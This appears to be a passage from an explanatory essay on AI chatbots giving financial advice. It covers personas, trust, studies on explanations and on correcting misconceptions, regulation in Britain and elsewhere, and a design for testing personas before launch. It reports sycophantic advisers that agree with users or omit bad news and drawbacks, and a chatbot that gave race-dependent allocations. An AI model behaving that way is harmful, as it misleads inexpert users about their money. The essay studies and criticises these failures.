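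Chatbots may also have the advantage that clients disclose more to them. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by the MIT economist Eric So and colleagues on what people will tell an adviser. Participants thought human advisers were more competent, but embarrassment made them more willing to open up to an AI. They were less willing to share information when frivolous spending had caused their trouble than when a medical emergency had. This could matter a good deal, because advice can't account for debts that a client hides.

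Two assumptions in *Money Doctors* limit how far it supports using an extroverted chatbot. In the basic model, both managers offer the same investment and differ only in how much each client trusts them, so trust cannot lead anyone to a worse product, as it could if a chatbot's persona changed its advice. The model also assumes that people start out taking too little risk. Encouragement to take more risk helps a saver who has kept everything in cash for twenty years but harms one about to move her emergency savings into shares.

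The economists themselves predict another problem, which they call pandering. When clients expect internet shares to keep rising, a trusted manager earns more by selling them internet shares than by talking them out of it. Gennaioli and colleagues cite an audit study by Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar in which advisers steered clients towards fashionable funds. Their theory therefore gives no reason to expect trusted advisers to correct their clients' mistakes. (Shleifer and Vishny had co-founded a money management firm, which makes this part of the theory the more striking.)

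### The case against it

Chatbot makers usually charge a subscription instead of a share of the client's wealth, but they too gain when users come back. If users prefer an adviser that agrees with them or leaves out bad news, that adviser will get better ratings and keep more users, just as participants in the 2025 experiment were more willing to use the extroverted adviser.

Sceptical clients sometimes catch confident but bad advice from human advisers, but inexpert chatbot users are poorly placed to do so. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, a finance professor imagines Suzy, a retired woman of 63 who asks a chatbot when to start drawing her state pension. She gets a calm, well-organised answer with the reasoning laid out, follows it and never calls a financial planner. The answer may have ignored her spouse's younger age and poor health, which can reverse the right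 decision, and she has no way of knowing that they mattered.

Suzy's chatbot isn't cheerful, but a polished, reasonable manner can discourage users from seeking a second opinion just as an extroverted one can. A company therefore doesn't solve the problem by choosing a less extroverted persona.

In Kapadia and colleagues' data, people who thought a piece of financial advice was better overall also trusted it more, and trust was the strongest correlate of how comfortable they would feel following it (standardised coefficient 0.594). These are correlations among questionnaire answers, and good advice would produce them too. Still, the researchers sensibly conclude that designers should help people assess the reasoning and risks behind advice and stop treating trust as the goal.

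The two sides are partly answering different questions. Supporters compare an engaging adviser with having no adviser, while critics compare it with a plainer or more careful one, so both could be right about the same chatbot.

### What ChatGPT's settings change

General chatbots now let users choose a persona. OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis to ChatGPT in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can also replace the default personality with Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical.

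OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT's personalities suggest that the choice of personality affects what an answer contains, although its help page says a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates" and leaves its abilities and safety rules unchanged. According to the descriptions, Friendly answers should bring out trade-offs and likely outcomes, with an occasional clarifying question, and OpenAI recommends this setting for decision support. Candid answers should point out risks and gaps, and Efficient answers may include citations. The description of Quirky mentions jokes and metaphors but no warnings about risk.

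The sample answers differ in content too. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates each setting with tips for a job interview. The low-warmth answer recommends researching the company, practising responses, preparing examples, bringing questions and confirming the logistics. The high-warmth answer opens with "You've got this" and leaves out the research and the logistics. OpenAI also promises "the same response length and completeness" for less warmth and less enthusiasm, but makes no such promise for more of either. The samples are only a few lines long, and real answers may be fuller. But if a warmer answer about a pension also left out two of five points, it could omit the fees.

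OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the rules it wants its models to follow. In a 2025 summary, OpenAI described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules against sycophancy and lying have more authority than the advice to express uncertainty and ask clarifying questions. That advice belongs to the weakest level, guidelines, yet inexpert users depend heavily on models following it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant complied with the Model Spec in 84% of tests and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, but these overall rates do not show how often the models admitted they were unsure.

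In May 2026, OpenAI launched a feature that lets American users connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT. It was first available to subscribers on the Pro plan and reached the cheaper Plus plan in June. OpenAI says in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT about money. It also says that the feature can help people "feel more confident" managing their finances but does not replace professional advice.

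Connecting financial accounts to ChatGPT should help people who leave important facts out of their questions, because ChatGPT can then see their balances, debts and spending. In OpenAI's example, a user who wants to save more gets general tips, such as cancelling subscriptions, before connecting accounts. Afterwards, the user gets a plan that caps restaurant spending at $450 a month, based on about $1,620 spent at restaurants since February. But a bank statement doesn't show when someone hopes to retire or how she would react to a large loss. Users who know that these facts matter can add them, and ChatGPT can store them.

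OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. The default model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines quality and accuracy, which is a much better standard than user satisfaction. But OpenAI gives no results for what users decided after reading the answers, and no separate scores for the Friendly, Quirky or Cynical settings.

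### Settling the advice before the tone

Drafting the advice plainly and then rewording it in the persona's style makes the persona less likely to change the substance, but it doesn't stop users from trusting mediocre advice too much because it reads pleasantly. No user study seems to have compared the decisions people make with this procedure to those they make with an ordinary persona prompt.

Another remedy is for the adviser to confirm what the user needs before recommending anything. It might write, "You need this money in two years, and losing a fifth of it would be a serious problem. Is that right?" This would catch preferences that the model had invented, as happened in the 2025 experiment, but not facts that nobody mentioned. Suzy would have confirmed an accurate summary that left out her spouse's health, so the adviser also needs a list of required questions to ask before it answers.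 The benefit may also be smaller than one would expect from the 2025 figures, since the misreadings in that experiment were not random.

Requiring the adviser to state each option's main drawback would address what was probably the extroverted adviser's worst habit. This need not make the adviser unpopular, since Kapadia's participants preferred the version that spelled out trade-offs when they saw three versions side by side. They rated the advice but did not act on it, so it is unknown whether that version would also have led them to make better choices.

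Wording that tracks real uncertainty is harder, since a persona can make both the model's tone and its stated confidence percentages less reliable. OpenAI says a good answer about money should be clear about uncertainty, assumptions and missing information. A lively answer should still become more hesitant where the plain draft was hesitant.

### Explanations help only sometimes

Many designers hope that users will catch errors if the AI explains its reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that whether users do depends on the task.

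In one study, 27 people worked on visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Alone, they got 37.0% right. After seeing the AI's answer they got 49.8% right, and after seeing its explanation as well they got 48.8%. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, but it raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

Explanations worked much better for 80 people who answered logic questions from American law school admission tests. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, and each person saw its answers in one of four forms.

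| What people saw | Accuracy | Wrong AI answers that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |

Only the people who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone. Even they failed to correct more than half of its errors. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had 20 people. Showing probabilities did not improve accuracy here, although it had looked like the most promising aid in a similar study of visual puzzles.

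Explanations may not help people judge financial advice, even though, like the logic questions, it comes in words. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the answer, but a question about a pension does not, so even explanations as good as those from Suzy's chatbot may not be enough.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Inexpert users have false beliefs as well as gaps in their knowledge. Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested whether a chatbot based on GPT-4o could correct such beliefs in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*. Participants rated ten statements about investing from −100 (disagree) to 100 (agree), without knowing that all ten were common misconceptions. They then explained why they found their top-rated statement convincing.

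The most useful of the three studies compared four groups totaling 721 people. In one group, the chatbot was instructed to change the person's mind, and in another, only to discuss the belief. A third group wrote down their own reasons without a chatbot, and the fourth did an unrelated task.

The chatbot that tried to correct people reduced their belief by 49 points relative to the unrelated task. The one that only discussed the belief had no significant effect on average, but it raised the share of people who became more convinced (by at least 5 points) from 10.8% to 27.6%. The share was just under 20% among people who wrote down their own reasons. A pleasant, open-ended conversation about money can therefore strengthen some people's mistaken beliefs even if the average doesn't change.

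Ross and colleagues suggest that a belief seems more reasonable when a chatbot discusses it without objecting. When they asked GPT-4o five times whether it agreed with each misconception, its answers were inconsistent, and it sometimes agreed. Newer models may be better at identifying misconceptions, but sycophancy could still keep them from objecting.

The 49-point effect is probably an overestimate. The researchers dropped people who had sent too few relevant messages, which they could do only in the group that had a long conversation with the chatbot. They kept 76% of that group and at least 95% of the others. The people they dropped may have been the hardest to persuade. But even if none of them had changed their minds, the effect would still be large, at about 37 points.

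A bigger limitation is that the researchers gave the chatbot finance professors' reasoning on the very misconception it had to correct. A deployed adviser has to notice a false belief without being told what to look for, in a message that may be about something else. An instruction to push back could also lead it to argue with users who are right, as some models did in *FIGS* when told to put accuracy first.

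In another of the studies, Ross and colleagues varied how advanced the chatbot's answers were. Answers pitched well below a person's own level of sophistication corrected beliefs by 29 points less than answers at their level, and people found the chatbot less competent. Answers pitched too high did about as well as matched ones. The result for low-pitched answers doesn't show that beginners dislike simple answers. The gap had to be at least three levels on what appears to be a seven-level scale, so only people who considered themselves at least moderately sophisticated could get an answer that far below them.

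In the first study, less sophisticated participants found the chatbot more credible and changed their minds more. The change was still visible ten days later among those who returned. This openness makes it possible to correct their beliefs, but a chatbot with the wrong answer would persuade them just as well. The researchers measured beliefs, not investments, so the study does not show whether anyone went on to handle money differently.

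### User controls, warnings and human help

Letting people set the persona themselves is appealing because tastes differ so much. In the study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, people who could adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders valued the control and reported greater trust, but their conversations had no correct answers. For financial advice, this control could make things worse, because a user might turn down the trait that made the adviser mention risks. A company could avoid that by letting users adjust the tone while keeping the required warnings fixed.

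Warnings about AI's limits are easy to give, but most people already know what they would say. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking about it. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 73% accepted that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood that they should check its sources, yet 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on what an AI told them. At least some respondents must therefore have known that AI can be wrong and still been happy to rely on it alone. In the fund experiment, disclosing a bank's interest in the outcome made no detectable difference.

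Comparing several chatbots might help users more than a warning would. Quartz describes a test by Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini, who gave seven free chatbots the same household cases in August 2025. The recommended emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. A user who saw both figures would learn that the answer was not settled, but would still have to choose between them. Chatbots trained on similar text may also make the same mistake.

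Savers can't get quick feedback on a retirement plan, but a company can give them quick feedback on smaller things, such as a fee calculation or a claim about tax, which the user could check against an official calculator. This might teach users how reliable the adviser is with facts. It might also make them trust its judgement too much, as happened when good advice on easy topics made people trust bad advice on hard ones.

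The usual last resort is to hand the user over to a human. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT users book a session with a local tax expert through the software company Intuit. This would fix cases where the chatbot detects that a question is beyond its ability. Suzy's chatbot did not, so a handover that depends on such detection would have missed her. Triggering handovers by topic and stakes would be safer, for example whenever a user is about to make an irreversible pension choice. People may also become less frank when a human joins the conversation, if So and his colleagues are right about embarrassment. And human advisers often give poor advice, as the Australian field study found.

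### What the law asks

Financial regulation developed around licensed advisers who owe clients a duty of care and carry insurance against mistakes, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out. That duty includes making suitable recommendations, and it mostly doesn't apply to general chatbots.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably come under its rules. The same recommendation from the same model could therefore be subject to a duty of suitability in an advice firm's app but not in a general chatbot. In the FCA's survey of young investors, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation if they lost money by following it.

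The FCA's executive director Sheldon Mills led a review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026. According to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*, he recommended that the regulator "secure and adapt" the boundary of what it regulates and develop a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial skills. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* that Mills wants Britain to review whether models like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating.

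Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reports that financial firms liked the prospect of cheaper advice. But in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk argues that giving everyone a "plausible-sounding chatbot" will not close the advice gap, and that firms will need "auditable suitability logic". An auditor could then see which facts about the client led to a recommendation, and check that the chatbot's cheerful persona was not among the reasons.

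The FCA responded cautiously in October. It is adding six of the recommendations to its existing work and urging AI providers to make the limits of chatbots' guidance clear, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*. In Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), board member Jessica Rusu warns that the distinction between regulated and unregulated AI advice is becoming less clear. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that three days later another official, Sara Woodroffe, said the FCA would not push for new legislation.

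American and European regulators have also focused on licensed firms. In 2024 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. That year ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, told investment firms that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. These duties apply to the firm that gives the advice, so they do not automatically extend to the maker of a general-purpose chatbot.

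None of these rules sets a standard for an adviser's personality. The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An upbeat tone that makes people's rankings of shares slightly worse would probably not be banned. A California law passed in 2025 prohibits AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional, but it doesn't restrict cheerful personas.

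In practice, Britain's Consumer Duty may come closest to addressing this problem. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, so a firm would struggle to defend an AI persona that it knew led customers to make worse choices. But the firm would know this only if it measured those choices.

### Testing two personas before launch

Suppose a company wants to choose between a lively and a plain persona of the same model for inexpert users. Financial experts write eight client cases and score each possible decision from 0 to 100 before anyone takes part. Some cases include a fact that the client reveals only if the adviser asks, such as a spouse's illness. Others repeat a case with only the client's race or gender changed. In the test by Chatterjee and colleagues, one chatbot, DeepSeek, recommended 75% in bonds for a household headed by a Black man and 30%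 for otherwise identical households headed by a white man or woman.

The company should then use a test of financial knowledge to select participants, because online volunteers may know more than the intended users. Kapadia's participants averaged 2.66 out of 3 on such a test. The company assigns the people it selects at random to the lively adviser, the plain adviser or no adviser. Everyone decides on each case, and those with an adviser also rate their satisfaction. Separately, experts score each adviser's recommendations with the tone removed.

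The company also needs a rule for choosing when satisfaction and decision quality disagree, and it has to set the rule before it sees the results. A reasonable one is to launch the better-liked persona only if the data rule out a loss of more than 3 points in decision quality. If people's average scores have a standard deviation of 20, the number needed for each persona is about

*n* = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3² ≈ 700

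That gives an 80% chance of passing a persona that is truly no worse.

Suppose users rate their satisfaction with the lively adviser at 5.6 out of 7 and with the plain one at 5.0, but their decisions score 61 with the lively adviser and 63 with the plain one. With 700 people using each adviser, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in decision scores runs from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 0.1. A company that checked only whether the lively persona was significantly worse would find that it wasn't and launch it. Under the rule, the persona fails because the loss could well be more than 3 points. If its users had scored 62.5, the interval would have run from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.6, and the persona would have passed.

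If a persona fails the test, the company should fix it and test it again. The company can add the drawbacks that the advice left out, or have the agent decide what to advise before it sets the tone. In many cases this should remove the conflict.

If repair does not work, supporters of engaging advisers still have a fair point, which is that a better adviser is no use to people who won't talk to it. The group without an adviser makes it possible to weigh this. If a share *u* of people use an adviser when offered it, and they score *d* with it and *s* alone, the average gain for everyone who gets the offer is

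*u*·(*d* − *s*)

Suppose that in a trial launch, 60% of people use the lively adviser and 50% use the plain one. If people would score 45 alone, the lively adviser raises the average score by 9.6 points and the plain one by 9.0. If they would score 55 alone, the gains are 3.6 and 4.0. The two advisers raise the average equally when people would score 51 alone. So the worse people would do without help, the more an engaging manner helps, even if the advice is somewhat worse.

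That calculation needs data on actual use rather than ratings of willingness. An average gain can also hide people who did worse with the lively adviser than they would have done alone, so the company should analyze the least knowledgeable participants separately and reject any persona that leaves them worse off than having no adviser.

Companies that already offer financial guidance could do all of this. OpenAI's finance professionals could score users' decisions as well as ChatGPT's answers, and repeat the scoring for each personality ChatGPT offers.
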